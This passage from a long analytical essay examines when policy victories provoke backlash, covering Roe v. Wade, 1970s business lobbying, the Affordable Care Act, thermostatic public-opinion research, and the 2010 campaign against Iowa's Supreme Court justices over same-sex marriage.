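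*Roe as We Know It*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, likewise concludes that the backlash began before the ruling, in response to legislation. The legal scholar Randy Beck accepts that there was earlier conflict but argues that the Court made it worse by broadening its ruling with each draft, according to a summary of his article by UFFL, an anti-abortion faculty group. Klarman makes a similar complaint. A narrower decision would hardly have satisfied the bishops, who had organized when only limited exceptions were proposed, but it might have kept less committed voters from joining them.

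Greenhouse and Siegel concede that events before 1973 cannot settle how much Roe v. Wade added to the conflict. Their evidence clears the Court of starting it, but not the reform movement. The Catholic bishops acted because abortion reform was spreading from state to state, as the standard theory of countermovements predicts. Reformers would have faced organized opponents even if they had avoided the courts.

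The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, after 49 years, and supporters of abortion rights have since been the ones organizing to recover what they lost.

### Business after the laws of around 1970

The closest parallel to an industry facing new regulation is how American business reacted to the consumer and environmental laws of the early 1970s. In 1970 Congress passed a far stricter Clean Air Act and a workplace safety law, and in 1972 it created a commission to regulate dangerous consumer products. The political scientist David Vogel describes this period in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), which Patashnik cites to support his view that a larger federal role led business to organize.

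Business lost many of these early fights because it was badly prepared. Only 175 firms had registered lobbyists in Washington in 1971, but nearly 2,500 did by 1982. Chief executives of large companies founded the Business Roundtable in 1972 to lobby in person. In 1978, business groups helped defeat a federal consumer protection agency that consumer advocates had sought for years.

The timing in this case fits the theory better than in any other case here, because most of the organizing came after the defeats. It is harder to square with a simple cost-benefit explanation, under which companies with so much at stake should have organized before the laws passed. Many executives probably did not see the danger until they had lost. Companies that know this history should be better able to see it in advance.

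But in the same decade, new campaign finance rules made it easier for corporations to fund candidates through political action committees. The economy also went into recession after 1973. Vogel gives the recession a great deal of weight, arguing that voters and politicians are more willing to impose costs on business when they think business can afford them. Some of the lobbying would probably have come without the new laws, but there is no way to check this because we can't observe the same period without them.

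The main statutes survived. Business was much better at blocking new laws than at repealing existing ones, and it could press agencies to write weaker rules or delay them. This was still a serious loss for the consumer movement, because its remaining plans depended on a Congress that no longer yielded to its demands.

### The Affordable Care Act

Opponents of the Affordable Care Act were fighting it well before it passed in 2010. According to Patashnik in Trending Globally, the law gave many different people a reason to object. It imposed a tax penalty on people who went without health insurance and taxed expensive insurance plans and medical devices. It cut Medicare payments to doctors and hospitals, which made older people fear for their coverage even though the law expanded some of their benefits. New minimum standards also led insurers to cancel some existing plans, which caused a separate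 outcry.

Doctors, hospitals and retired people were already well organized when the Affordable Care Act passed. The Republican Party had voted against the law as a bloc and had a strong incentive to keep opposing it. Republicans gained more than 60 House seats in 2010. Patashnik thinks the reaction was stronger because Barack Obama was the first Black president, but he notes that earlier attempts to change people's health care had also met strong resistance.

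In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the core of the Affordable Care Act but allowed states to refuse its expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. A repeal bill failed in the Senate by one vote in 2017. Later that year Congress reduced the penalty for being uninsured to zero, and in 2019 it abolished the taxes on expensive plans and medical devices. Opponents therefore got rid of several of the provisions they hated most, even though the law survived. The repeal attempt also provoked a backlash in defense of the law. By 2017 millions of people had insurance through it, so the fear of losing coverage, which had once helped its opponents, now helped its defenders.

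Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver, in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2014), call the first half of this story self-undermining feedback, in which a policy's own effects weaken its support. This can happen when a policy causes losses its designers didn't expect, as with the canceled insurance plans, and the people who lose are able to fight back. A policy may also fail to build support, since a program can help people for years without turning them into its defenders. Lawrence Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, studied the same law's effects on public opinion and argue that other forces can sometimes cancel out those effects.

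### When the expected backlash did not come

The first of Patashnik's three cases without a backlash concerns air traffic control. SoRelle describes it as deregulation, but the chapter is named for the controllers, who suffered a major defeat in their 1981 strike. More than 12,000 of them walked out illegally on August 3. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, and most refused and lost their jobs, according to Georgetown University's *The Downward Path We've Trod* (2021).

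The controllers had strong motives to fight back and some experience of doing so. According to the magazine America, their union had tried lobbying and organized sickouts in the 1970s, when inflation was eroding their pay. But federal employees had no legal right to strike, so Reagan could present the firings as enforcing the law. The firings also destroyed the union's means of resistance, since its members no longer had labor to withhold. Other unions held a huge march in Washington that September, but they did not get the strikers rehired, and no lasting campaign to reverse the decision followed.

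The second case is the rescue of the savings and loan industry. Hundreds of these institutions, which took deposits and made home loans, failed in the 1980s, and the bailout that Congress approved in 1989 eventually cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. Although the public paid for the failures of badly run businesses, no single group of taxpayers lost enough to make organizing worthwhile, and much of the money protected ordinary depositors. Politicians of both parties had been close to the industry, so neither party was well placed to lead opposition to the bailout.

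The bank bailouts of 2008 had many of the same features, and Patashnik counts the populist anger against them among his examples of backlash, so diffuse costs can't be the whole explanation. The parties were further apart by 2008, the beneficiaries were famous Wall Street firms, and many voters were losing their homes and jobs when the rescue came. Two cases that differ in at least three ways can't show which difference mattered most.

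The third case is evidence that unpopular beneficiaries are not enough to cause a backlash. In 1996 Congress barred people with drug felony convictions from food stamps and cash welfare for life, unless their state chose otherwise. Most states later lifted or loosened the ban. Few groups in American politics are more readily labeled "undeserving," and Patashnik lists benefits for the undeserving as a motive for backlash. But restoring these benefits cost little and took nothing noticeable away from anyone else. It also happened one state at a time, so opponents had no national vote to rally against.

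These cases fit Patashnik's claim that opponents need means and opportunities as well as a motive, although a missing means or opportunity is usually easy to find in hindsight. The cases do show that large losses, or help for a despised group, do not always provoke organized opposition.

### Which gains lasted, and why

Of the victories that provoked a long fight, only *Roe* was reversed outright. Both *Roe* and *Brown* began as Supreme Court rulings and met fierce resistance, but Congress backed *Brown* with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let officials withhold federal money from districts that would not desegregate. It never passed a law to protect *Roe*. To undo a ruling that no statute supports, opponents only need to change the majority on the Court, and *Roe*'s opponents could work toward that in every presidential election. To repeal a statute, opponents need the House, the Senate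 and usually the president at the same time.

The many decision points where opponents can fight a law also let its defenders block repeal. The Affordable Care Act survived in 2017 because its opponents, who controlled Congress and the presidency, fell one Senate vote short of repealing it.

Opponents did better when they attacked parts of a law. In the health care fight, they removed provisions that imposed visible costs but left most of those that paid for people's insurance, which millions would have noticed losing. A law that mainly restrains companies is more vulnerable because people are less likely to notice losing a benefit such as slightly cleaner air. But the environmental statutes of the 1970s also lasted, so a law can evidently survive without beneficiaries who would notice its loss. Permanent agencies enforced those statutes, and organized environmental groups could sue when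 the agencies did not.

Opponents also limited their losses by moving the fight elsewhere. White parents in Mississippi took their children out of the public schools, and business turned from the laws it had lost to the ones not yet passed. A movement that watched only for repeal would have thought itself safe in both cases. The desegregation order was about as decisive as a legal victory can be, but it didn't stop white parents from leaving the public schools, and the state legislature was willing to subsidize their departure.

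Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019) considers how lawmakers can protect policies that serve scattered or marginalized groups. He suggests making a program more generous to the poor only after it is established, paying attention to reforms that threaten people's social identities, and relying more on taxes that few people notice. He expects these steps to improve the odds but not to neutralize opponents completely. The Affordable Care Act gives the advice some support, since its penalty for being uninsured, probably its most visible cost, did not survive.

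But hiding a policy's costs is also risky, because people who lose something without warning may be angrier than people who were told to expect it. Supporters of the health care law found this when the cancellation letters went out. Patashnik's own work also provides a democratic objection. In some backlashes, voters punish politicians for policies the public never wanted, and they can't do that if they don't know what a policy is costing them.

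## Does the public turn against policy that goes too far?

In Wlezien's thermostatic model, resistance to unwanted policy is a normal part of democracy. Voters call for more policy when they have less than they want and stop once they have enough, much as a thermostat turns on the heat when a room is too cold and turns it off once the room is warm. A movement that wins a law should therefore expect less demand for the next one. Whether it should also expect a stronger reaction depends on how far the law goes.

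### What the model predicts

Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, put the model in one line:

R = P* − P

P is the amount of policy people have, P* is the amount they prefer, and R is the relative preference. The table again uses the imaginary voter who wants an industry's regulation at 60, and adds a law that goes too far and then an accident.

| Situation | Preferred level (P*) | Actual policy (P) | Relative preference (R) |
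|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new law | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| After a modest law | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| After a law that overshoots | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| The same strong law, after an accident alarms the public | 80 | 70 | +10 |

R is negative only after the law that overshoots, and even then the voter wants a weaker law rather than full repeal. Policy at 70 is 10 points above what the voter prefers, but full repeal would return it to 40, which is 20 points below. If opponents treated a negative R as a mandate for repeal, the public would soon want more regulation again.

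The last row shows how events can save a law from backlash. An accident raises the preferred level to 80, so the same law that seemed excessive now seems too weak.

The model is hard to test because nobody observes P*. Pollsters rarely ask how much the government should spend on health, and few people could answer. They ask whether it spends too much, too little or about the right amount, which measures R. Soroka and Wlezien therefore estimate a regression:

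R = a + b₁P + b₂W + e

W contains stand-ins for the preferred level, a is a constant, and e is what the equation leaves unexplained. If the public behaves like a thermostat, b₁ is negative: when the preferred level stays the same, more policy goes with less demand for further increases. For defense, the stand-in is the share of Americans who disliked Russia minus the share who liked it. For domestic programs, it is the "misery index", the unemployment rate plus the inflation rate. Most of the equations also include a trend over time, because preferred spending can rise steadily for other reasons.

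If the preferred level rises along with spending but the stand-ins in W don't capture its rise, the public will seem less responsive than it is.

A companion equation for politicians predicts that spending will grow faster in years that follow strong public demand for it. The thermostat works only if the public responds to policy and politicians respond to the public, but a movement that has just won is mainly concerned with the public's response.

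### Spending in the United States, Britain and Canada

Soroka and Wlezien compared government spending with survey answers in the three countries between 1976 and 2002, although the British surveys stop in 1995 and the Canadian ones begin in 1984. They measured demand by net support, the percentage of people who say the government spends too little minus the percentage who say it spends too much.

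In the United States, higher spending went with lower net support for more spending in all six areas examined: defense, welfare, health, education, the environment and big cities. An extra $10 billion for defense, a rise of about 3.3 percent, lowered net support for more defense spending by 2.1 points.

The British response looks far larger. An extra £1 billion for defense, about 4 percent, lowered net support by 15 points. Some of this difference comes from the method, because the American figure counts only the immediate effect after controlling for the previous year's opinion, and the British figure doesn't include that control. But Soroka and Wlezien judge the British public more responsive even after accounting for the size and variability of spending in each country. Britons also responded clearly to spending on health and education, and less clearly to spending on roads.

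In Canada, higher spending was associated with less public support for further spending in all five domestic areas, but the association was statistically significant only for welfare and the environment. For defense, the researchers found a thermostatic response only when they dropped the time trend, and it was weak.

Soroka and Wlezien had predicted this order based on federalism. In Britain, at least before devolution, one national government made most of the decisions. In the United States and Canada, national and regional governments make policy in the same areas, sometimes in opposite directions. A Canadian who hears that welfare spending is rising may not know whether Ottawa or the province is responsible, or whether the total has gone up. They found further support for this explanation when they separated spending in each area from the general trend in social spending. Britons reacted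 to spending on health and education specifically, while Canadians mostly reacted to the general trend.

The evidence on federalism is still limited. Three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so a random guess would have a one in six chance of getting the order right. Britain and Canada also differ in many other ways, and some of the Canadian series cover only 14 years.

Research on Canada gives the idea more support. Wlezien and Soroka (2011), in *Federalism and Public Responsiveness to Policy*, found that Canadians' demand for federal welfare spending fell when either federal or provincial spending rose, and by the same amount in each case. If that holds for other policies, a movement that wins in several provinces may find less public demand for a national law, even though national policy hasn't changed.

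*What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) narrows the original claim, using a longer series of American data on education, the environment, health and welfare from 1976 to 2019. People mostly responded to total spending across the four areas. A $100 billion increase in the total, in 2012 dollars, lowered net support for more spending by about 2.4 points. Spending within an area had no clear separate effect, except perhaps for welfare, and opinion on education did not respond reliably to anything the researchers measured.

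Demand for environmental programs could therefore fall because Congress had spent more on health. But the amount of social spending that Americans preferred rose with national income over the period studied, so a program can grow for decades without exhausting public demand for it.

Almost all of this evidence concerns budgets, which researchers can measure in dollars. Regulation has no natural unit, so it is harder to measure how much a new law adds.

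### How could inattentive voters respond?

Most people pay little attention to politics, and very few could say whether Congress raised or cut environmental spending last year, so it is a little surprising that public opinion responds to policy changes like a thermostat at all.

Soroka and Wlezien explain the public's response to policy through news coverage. In the Niskanen Center podcast episode *How does the public move right when policy moves left?*, they said that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of the direction of national policy. People don't need to know the amounts, only whether the government is doing more or less than before. They also find that the response extends beyond the best-informed voters and a shrinking group in the political middle.

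Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, think that voters need to know even less. Most Americans know which party holds the White House, and the public as a whole knows that Democrats usually favor more government and Republicans less, except on defense. A voter who knows both can usually guess the direction of policy correctly without following it. The researchers call this the implied thermostat.

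Atkinson and colleagues give the Affordable Care Act as an example. Its central feature, the requirement to buy insurance, came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the law resembled one that the Republican Mitt Romney had championed as governor of Massachusetts. Americans nevertheless saw it as decidedly liberal. Atkinson and colleagues say this was because a Democratic president championed it and almost every vote for it came from Democrats.

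*Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018) shows how poll results can swing without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a third of voters want even more government than Democrats provide, a third want even less than Republicans provide, and a third are in between. Under a Democratic president, only the first group wants more, so a poll finds 33 percent in favor of more government. Under a Republican president, the middle group does too, and the figure rises to 67 percent. A reporter comparing the two polls might describe a huge shift to the left, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

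If voters follow news about policy, demand should fall when a movement wins something. If they instead infer policy only from the president's party, demand for a cause associated with that party should fall whether or not the movement wins anything, and a victory under the other party's president might have little effect on demand.

Van Hauwaert and colleagues tested the effects of total spending and the president's party together and found evidence for both. Net support for social spending was about three points lower under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. Controlling for the president's party only slightly reduced the estimated effect of total spending, so voters must get some information about policy from something other than the president's party. Wlezien's original research found no effect of the president's party, which suggests that voters have come to rely on it more.

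### Opinion that cycles, opinion that stays put and opinion that trends

The implied thermostat should work only on issues that regularly divide the parties, because on other issues voters can't infer from a change of president what will happen to policy. Atkinson and colleagues therefore distinguish three patterns. Opinion on party issues cycles, moving away from whichever party holds the White House. Opinion on nonparty issues may drift or stay where it is, but doesn't follow changes of president. During a long cultural shift, opinion moves in one direction for decades, whoever is in office.

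For the tests in their 2018 paper, Coggins and colleagues sorted 364 survey questions, asked a total of 7,693 times, into 66 series on particular policies. For each series they calculated the yearly change in liberal opinion and reversed its sign under Republican presidents, so a negative number always meant movement away from the president's side.

| Type of issue | Examples | What opinion did |
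|---|---|---|
| Party issues | Taxes, health care, business regulation | Moved away from the president's party, on average, in 20 of 21 series; about half of these results were statistically significant |
| Nonparty issues | Public lands, space, Social Security | Moved away in 4 of 10 series, none of them significantly |
| Cultural shifts | Equality for Black Americans, women and gay people | Became more liberal in all three series, by about 4 to 7 points a decade |

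The cycles are real but modest. Opinion on regulating business moved away from the president's side by about 0.4 points a year, or roughly three points over two terms. That could matter in a close election.

These results also count against the claim in Soroka and Wlezien's later book that the public responds wherever an issue is important enough. Crime and Social Security are important to voters, yet opinion on them did not follow changes of president. Coggins and colleagues argue that the parties' positions on these issues have been too similar, or have differed too briefly, for voters to infer much from who is in power. If they are right, the meaning of a poll about AI regulation depends partly on whether the parties have taken lasting and opposite sides on it.

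The equality issues are the most serious exception to the thermostat. Over these decades, governments adopted more policies in favor of equality and the public became more supportive of equality. The public's preferred level of policy (P*) was rising along with policy itself (P). Part of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones. On whether women should have an equal role with men, the oldest and youngest generations in the surveys were almost 50 points apart. But people also changed their minds during their lives, and support within each generation rose by about 22 points over 36 years.

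The weak point in this scheme is deciding which issues belong in which group. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting is partly subjective, although they say they didn't let the results dictate it. For example, they list abortion among the party issues, and it passes their test, but liberal opinion on it moved only between about 60 and 70 percent over half a century. In a footnote, they cite abortion as a rare example of an issue on which opinion hardly changes.

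Opinion on an issue can also trend in one direction for years and then start moving against the party in power. Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled* reports that attitudes on race and immigration shifted after Joe Biden succeeded Donald Trump, and that both parties' voters moved to the right on immigration. It suggests that these attitudes may now move against the party in the White House, as opinion on taxes does. Falling media attention to racial justice and rising attention to the border could also explain the change, and one change of president is too little to establish a cycle. But a movement can't be sure that a thirty-year trend in its favor will continue, especially once a party adopts its cause.

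### Do voters punish the party that wins?

Political Wire's *Voters Like A Political Party Until It Passes Laws* (2018) quotes the political scientist Matt Grossmann, who wrote that "policy victories usually result in a mobilized opposition and electoral losses." The thermostatic model can account for the electoral losses. It does not explain the mobilized opposition because it involves no organizations, though a party that gains votes from the public's shift may well be a useful ally to opponents.

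Grossmann and Wlezien (2024), in *A Thermostatic Model of Congressional Elections*, later tested the electoral part of the claim on every congressional election since 1948. They added the direction of the policies Congress had adopted to the usual explanations, such as the economy and the president's popularity. Voters turned against parties that had moved policy further left or right, in presidential years as well as midterms. According to Wlezien's earlier research, policy movement explains about half of the votes that a party tends to lose in presidential elections by being in office.

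The president's party nearly always loses ground at midterms, so a bad result does not necessarily show that voters disliked a particular law. Grossmann and Wlezien found that a large penalty remained after accounting for policy. *An Econometric Evaluation of Competing Explanations for The Midterm Gap* (Knight 2014) examines three possible reasons for such losses, none of which requires voters to object to a law. Voters may prefer to support the opposition at midterms, the president's supporters may turn out only in presidential years, or voters' ideology may return to normal after an unusual election.

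The Democrats' heavy losses in 2010 probably had several of these causes. Grossmann and Wlezien cite research by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, who attribute part of the losses to the Affordable Care Act. In their account, voting for the law made Democratic members seem further from their constituents' views. Some of those members would have lost anyway because it was a midterm election during a weak economy.

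A law can survive even if some of the legislators who passed it lose their seats, as the Affordable Care Act did. A movement can accept some of those losses, but its allies in the legislature may be less willing to. Legislators who expect voters to punish them have a reason to refuse the movement's next request.

### Court rulings provoke a shorter reaction

Klarman argues that court decisions are unusually likely to provoke the public. In *Backlash and Legitimation* (2014), Ura tested how long such reactions last. He compared US Supreme Court rulings from 1956 to 2009 that made the front page of the *New York Times* with public mood, an index that combines dozens of survey questions to measure how liberal Americans want policy to be.

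Each additional liberal ruling was followed by a conservative shift of 0.09 points in public mood that same year. About 28 percent of this reaction then faded each year, while opinion slowly moved toward the Court's position. The two effects canceled out after about two years, and in the long run mood ended up 0.09 points more liberal than it would have been without the ruling. Each effect is small, but the Court issues several important rulings a year, and a typical year's decisions moved mood by about half a point, first away from the Court's position and then toward it.

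An older study by Thomas Marshall, which Ura reexamines, suggests a similar delay. Marshall compared polls taken before and after 18 rulings. His estimates imply that opinion first moves about seven points away from the Court, then moves back about two points a year, and favors the Court's position after a little more than three years.

Ura found that each important liberal law eventually lowered liberal mood by 0.26 points and that, unlike the effect of Court rulings, this effect did not reverse. One explanation is that Americans associate the Court, but not Congress, with the Constitution and fair procedure, so some of those who dislike a ruling come to accept it.

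Public mood largely measures whether people want the government to do more, so its permanent drop after a law may only mean that the law worked and stayed in force, not that people remain hostile to it.

Ura also found no clear immediate response to laws, and suggests that people react while Congress is still debating them. The Court announces its decision on a single day, but a major bill spends months in the news. Comparing polls from before and after the president signs a bill may therefore miss much of the reaction.

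His results are an average over five decades and many issues. They also depend on public trust in the Court, so they may not hold for rulings made when fewer people trust it.

### Why did opinion move after *Dobbs* but not after *Obergefell*?

In his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Which Political Victories Cause Backlash?*, Scott Alexander observes that some major political victories change public opinion and others don't. In 2022, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overturned *Roe v. Wade* and let states ban abortion. After a long stalemate, opinion shifted strongly toward abortion rights, by about the same amount among supporters of each party. Alexander finds no turn against same-sex marriage after the Court legalized it nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015, and no change in opinion on government-run health care after the Affordable Care Act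 passed in 2010.

The three patterns explain *Obergefell* fairly well. Support for gay equality had been rising for decades under presidents of both parties, and opinion of that kind shouldn't reverse when policy changes to match it. Consistent with this, Bishin and colleagues found no backlash against gay rights in either surveys or experiments.

*Dobbs* is harder to explain. Abortion counts as a party issue in this scheme, so opinion should move away from the president's party. The president in 2022 was a Democrat, so voters who inferred policy from his party would have become slightly less favorable to abortion rights. Opinion instead moved toward abortion rights, and by much more than the usual drift. Wlezien's original model fits the episode better, because people seem to have reacted to the policy itself. Atkinson and colleagues allow for this. They say that voters sometimes know what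 has happened to policy and infer it only when they don't, and very few policy changes get as much attention as the end of *Roe*.

The simplest explanation may be how far each ruling was from what the public already wanted. According to Eskridge, a legal scholar who has studied the marriage movement, same-sex couples won the right to marry in their first state in 2003 and nationwide only a dozen years later because public opinion had changed so much. *Obergefell* therefore moved policy (P) closer to what most people preferred (P*), while *Dobbs* moved it further away, since most Americans had long supported a right to abortion early in pregnancy.

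Some earlier evidence suggests that abortion opinion works this way. Ura cites a study by Wlezien and Malcolm Goggin covering the 1980s, when the Supreme Court was letting states regulate abortion more strictly. As it did so, more people said they were satisfied with abortion policy "as it is now". That is what one would expect if many of them had wanted more limits than *Roe* allowed, but not a ban.

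Whether polls show that people changed their minds after *Dobbs* depends on the question asked. A woman who thinks abortion should be legal for the first fifteen weeks might call herself "pro-life" while *Roe* protects later abortions, and "pro-choice" once her state bans nearly all of them, without changing her view of what the law should be. If she also began to support legal abortion at twenty weeks, her policy preference would have changed, and the thermostat alone could not explain it. Both kinds of change probably happened after *Dobbs*, but a single poll question can't show how much of each there was.

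One of Alexander's other explanations is that the public may react only against conservative victories, perhaps because liberals have more influence in the media or because people expect society to become more liberal. This doesn't fit the broader evidence, since Ura finds that liberal laws make public mood more conservative, and Grossmann and Wlezien find that voters punish movement in either direction.

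Alexander also suggests that opinion moves when people quickly hear about a sympathetic victim. After *Dobbs*, news outlets widely covered a ten-year-old rape victim from Ohio who had trouble getting an abortion. Such stories may well have made the reaction larger, but identifiable victims are not enough to cause one. The Affordable Care Act also had identifiable victims, the people whose insurers canceled their plans, but Alexander sees no shift in opinion on government-run health care.

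Of Alexander's examples, the Affordable Care Act remains the hardest to fit to the thermostat model. Health care is a party issue, and in Coggins and colleagues' data, opinion on health care reform moved away from the president's side by almost 0.6 points a year on average. The wording of the question may explain why Alexander finds no such movement. The law left private insurers in place, so people could object to it without changing their view of a government-run system. Timing may also matter, because the fight in Congress gave voters a year to react before the law passed.

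Alexander notes that he has only about five examples and that the pattern may be random. Distance from public opinion fits *Dobbs* and *Obergefell* well, but he picked the cases because they differed, and almost any theory can explain two contrasting cases afterwards. Ura's findings can't settle the matter, because the average effect he found for one ruling is less than a tenth of a point on a measure that covers every issue. If the response to *Dobbs* follows the pattern Ura found for earlier rulings, the movement toward abortion rights should have begun to fade by about 2025. If it hasn't, that would be a reason to think that people's preferred policy had changed, or that the Court can no longer persuade the public.

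## Do voters react, or do organized elites lead the reaction?

Support for gay rights in the United States rose for decades, yet over the same period opponents amended state constitutions, removed judges from office and raised a great deal of money. Bishin and colleagues attribute this resistance to elite-led mobilization. To test the idea, they looked for a change in public opinion and studied who paid for a campaign against three judges and who voted in it.

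### Looking for a change of mind

For the first test, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues recruited 2,402 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Each person read one of four invented news stories, chosen at random. In one story, a court legalized same-sex marriage in Oregon, and in another, the state legislature did. The third described a gay pride parade. The fourth was about gun control and served as the comparison.

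The researchers then measured how warmly people felt toward gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage, and how much the issue mattered to them. Participants rated their warmth on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. If progress on gay rights provokes a backlash, people who read about it should have felt colder, opposed same-sex marriage more, or cared more about the issue than people who read about gun control.

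The researchers found no backlash in the whole sample or among evangelical Christians, people prone to worry about threats, or people who believe strongly in social hierarchy. The story about a court ruling produced no more backlash than the one about a legislature, which counts against Klarman's view that judges are especially likely to provoke the public.

An invented story about Oregon may not threaten anyone very much, so the researchers also used a real event. On June 26, 2013, the US Supreme Court struck down the part of the Defense of Marriage Act that limited same-sex couples' access to federal benefits. The same day, it let stand a ruling against California's ban on same-sex marriage. Over the following days, Bishin and colleagues gave the gun control story to a new sample and compared the answers with those of people who had read it before the rulings. All three measures had barely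 moved. *Should we fear opinion backlash on gay marriage* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar comparison they had made around the oral arguments in these cases. After the arguments, the public seemed, if anything, slightly warmer toward gay people.

However, the second survey ran for only three days after the rulings, according to UC Irvine's *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash* (2015). That is long enough to detect immediate anger, but not a reaction that built up over a summer of sermons and advertisements, which is how any elite-led persuasion would work. The finding is also less certain for small groups, such as evangelicals, than for the whole sample, because fewer answers make the estimate noisier.

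In *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, Flores and Barclay surveyed the same people before and after the 2013 rulings, including some in states where same-sex marriage became legal in the meantime. The Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) reports that they found no large or lasting negative reaction, and that new policies favoring a minority tend to reduce opposition to it. Over a longer period, political scientists writing for Good Authority found that approval of same-sex marriage rose faster than the national trend in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Vermont, the three states where favorable court decisions had stood longest. Those states were already more supportive, so the rulings may not have caused the faster rise, but they evidently didn't prevent it.

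### Who paid to remove Iowa's judges?

In April 2009 the Iowa Supreme Court overturned the state's ban on same-sex marriage. About 27 percent of Iowans agreed with that result at the time. Three of the justices, Marsha Ternus, Michael Streit and David Baker, faced a retention election in November 2010. In these elections the judge has no opponent, and voters decide whether to keep the judge in office. All three lost, each with between 45 and 46 percent of the vote. They were the first Iowa justices to lose since the state began holding retention elections 48 years earlier.

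Opponents of the ruling immediately pressed for a constitutional amendment, but for sixteen months nobody publicly tied the issue to the justices' retention election. Then, on August 6, 2010, Bob Vander Plaats, who had just lost the Republican primary for governor, launched a campaign to remove the justices. If the ruling had enraged ordinary Iowans, one might expect such a campaign to have started at once.

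Bishin and colleagues found that this campaign raised $990,851 from six contributions, and that about 1 percent of the money came from Iowa. To check whether Iowans were reluctant to give to politicians, they looked at the challengers in two other statewide races that year.

| Campaign in Iowa, 2010 | Number of donors | Average contribution | Share from within Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the three justices | 6 | about $165,000 | 1% |
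| Roxanne Conlin, for US Senate | 1,623 | $2,251 | about 60% |
| Terry Branstad, for governor | 13,995 | $630 | about 76% |

Conlin lost by nearly 31 points, but she attracted hundreds of times as many donors as the campaign against the justices.

The Iowa campaign also relied more on out-of-state money than similar campaigns elsewhere. Between 2010 and 2014, 18 of the 107 judges who stood for retention faced opponents who spent more than $1,000. Outside Iowa, almost 62 percent of the money in these races came from the judge's own state. Bishin and colleagues give Iowa's average as 18 percent, but this figure appears to include a 2012 campaign against a fourth justice, David Wiggins, over the same ruling. That campaign raised 68 percent of its money in Iowa, and Wiggins kept his seat with 54.5 percent of the vote.

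The campaign's funding fits an elite-led effort very well, but it is much weaker evidence about voters. People who are angry at a judge can vote without donating, and a committee with six rich backers doesn't need small donations, which candidates like Branstad spend months collecting. Outside money also doesn't guarantee a win. In Alaska, opponents of Justice Dana Fabe, who objected to her record on abortion, raised 96 percent of their money from other states, and she survived. They had less than $70,000 to spend, but Justice Lloyd Karmeier of Illinois also survived in 2014, when his opponents raised $3 million. The Iowa campaign must have reached voters who were receptive to its message.

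### Who turned over the ballot?

To learn which voters responded, Bishin and colleagues looked at roll-off, the share of people who vote in the main race but leave a lesser one blank. Roll-off is usually high in judicial elections, and Iowa printed these on the back of the ballot. In 2002, when Streit was last on the ballot, about 1,026,000 people voted for governor and only 621,000 of them voted on Streit, a roll-off of 39 percent. Roll-off fell to 13 percent in 2010.

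Opponents of the justices used advertisements and automated phone calls to tell people to turn the ballot over. They arranged for more than 100 pastors to speak against the justices on the three Sundays before the election, and 834 pastors signed a petition. The justices refused to campaign or raise money, and a group supporting them began advertising less than three weeks before the vote.

The researchers reasoned that if the public was reacting broadly, roll-off should have fallen most in counties where turnout had risen most. If religious leaders had mobilized their followers, it should have fallen most in counties with many evangelicals. Across Iowa's 99 counties, changes in turnout made no detectable difference, but where the evangelical share was ten percentage points higher, roll-off fell by a further six or seven points. Support for the two justices who had also stood in 2002 fell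 further in counties with more evangelicals too, even after the researchers controlled for each county's 2008 vote on Barack Obama.

Bishin and colleagues' equation predicts that roll-off in Streit's race would fall by 18 points even in a county with no evangelicals and no change in turnout, so their results don't support their conclusion that roll-off fell only in evangelical counties. The statewide fall was 26 points, which means that roughly two-thirds of it had nothing to do with how evangelical a county was. The campaign therefore reached far beyond the churches, though much of this wider fall may have been due to publicity, since both sides eventually told voters to turn over their ballots and the race was national news.

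The evangelical effect is also large largely because voters in heavily evangelical counties had been unusually likely to skip the judicial races in 2002. By 2010 they were about as likely to vote in them as anyone else, or slightly more so. In an analysis of 2010 alone that included Obama's 2008 vote, a county's evangelical share no longer reliably predicted how many voters skipped the races or supported the justices. Evangelical counties changed the most, but they ended up voting much as their usual politics would predict. This fits a campaign that turned an obscure judicial race into a partisan one.

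Turnout is also a weak sign of public anger, because most people who were angry about the ruling would have come out to vote for governor anyway. Evangelicals did care more about the issue. In a survey of Iowans, 55 percent of them said that gay marriage was a very important issue or the most important one, compared with 25 percent of everyone else. But county totals would look the same whether evangelicals organized themselves or their leaders organized them, so they cannot show whether a pastor's sermon or a voter's own convictions came first.

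Most Iowans already opposed same-sex marriage when the court ruled, so the campaign does not seem to have needed to change anyone's mind. Support for same-sex marriage grew after the ruling, to about 36 percent by March 2011. The organizers only had to tell people who disagreed with the ruling that the justices responsible for it were on the back of the ballot. More than half a million Iowans then voted to remove Streit. Elites led this reaction, and it succeeded because many ordinary voters joined it.

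The three Iowa justices lost their jobs whether the voters' opinions were new or old, but the difference mattered a good deal to the movement. A public that was turning against same-sex marriage might have gone on to amend the state constitution. As it was, same-sex couples in Iowa could still marry after the vote.

### When opinion did turn

Opinion has sometimes moved against gay rights after a victory. In June 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down laws against gay sex in *Lawrence v. Texas*. Over the next seven months, the highest court in Massachusetts legalized same-sex marriage there in two decisions, both known as *Goodridge*. *Gay Marriage, Public Opinion and the Courts* (Persily, Egan and Wallsten 2006) found that more Americans expressed hostile views of gay sex and gay marriage immediately after *Lawrence*. The hostility continued through both *Goodridge* decisions and the 2004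 election. Opinion didn't return to its earlier level until the summer of 2005, and liberals and conservatives had moved further apart in the meantime.

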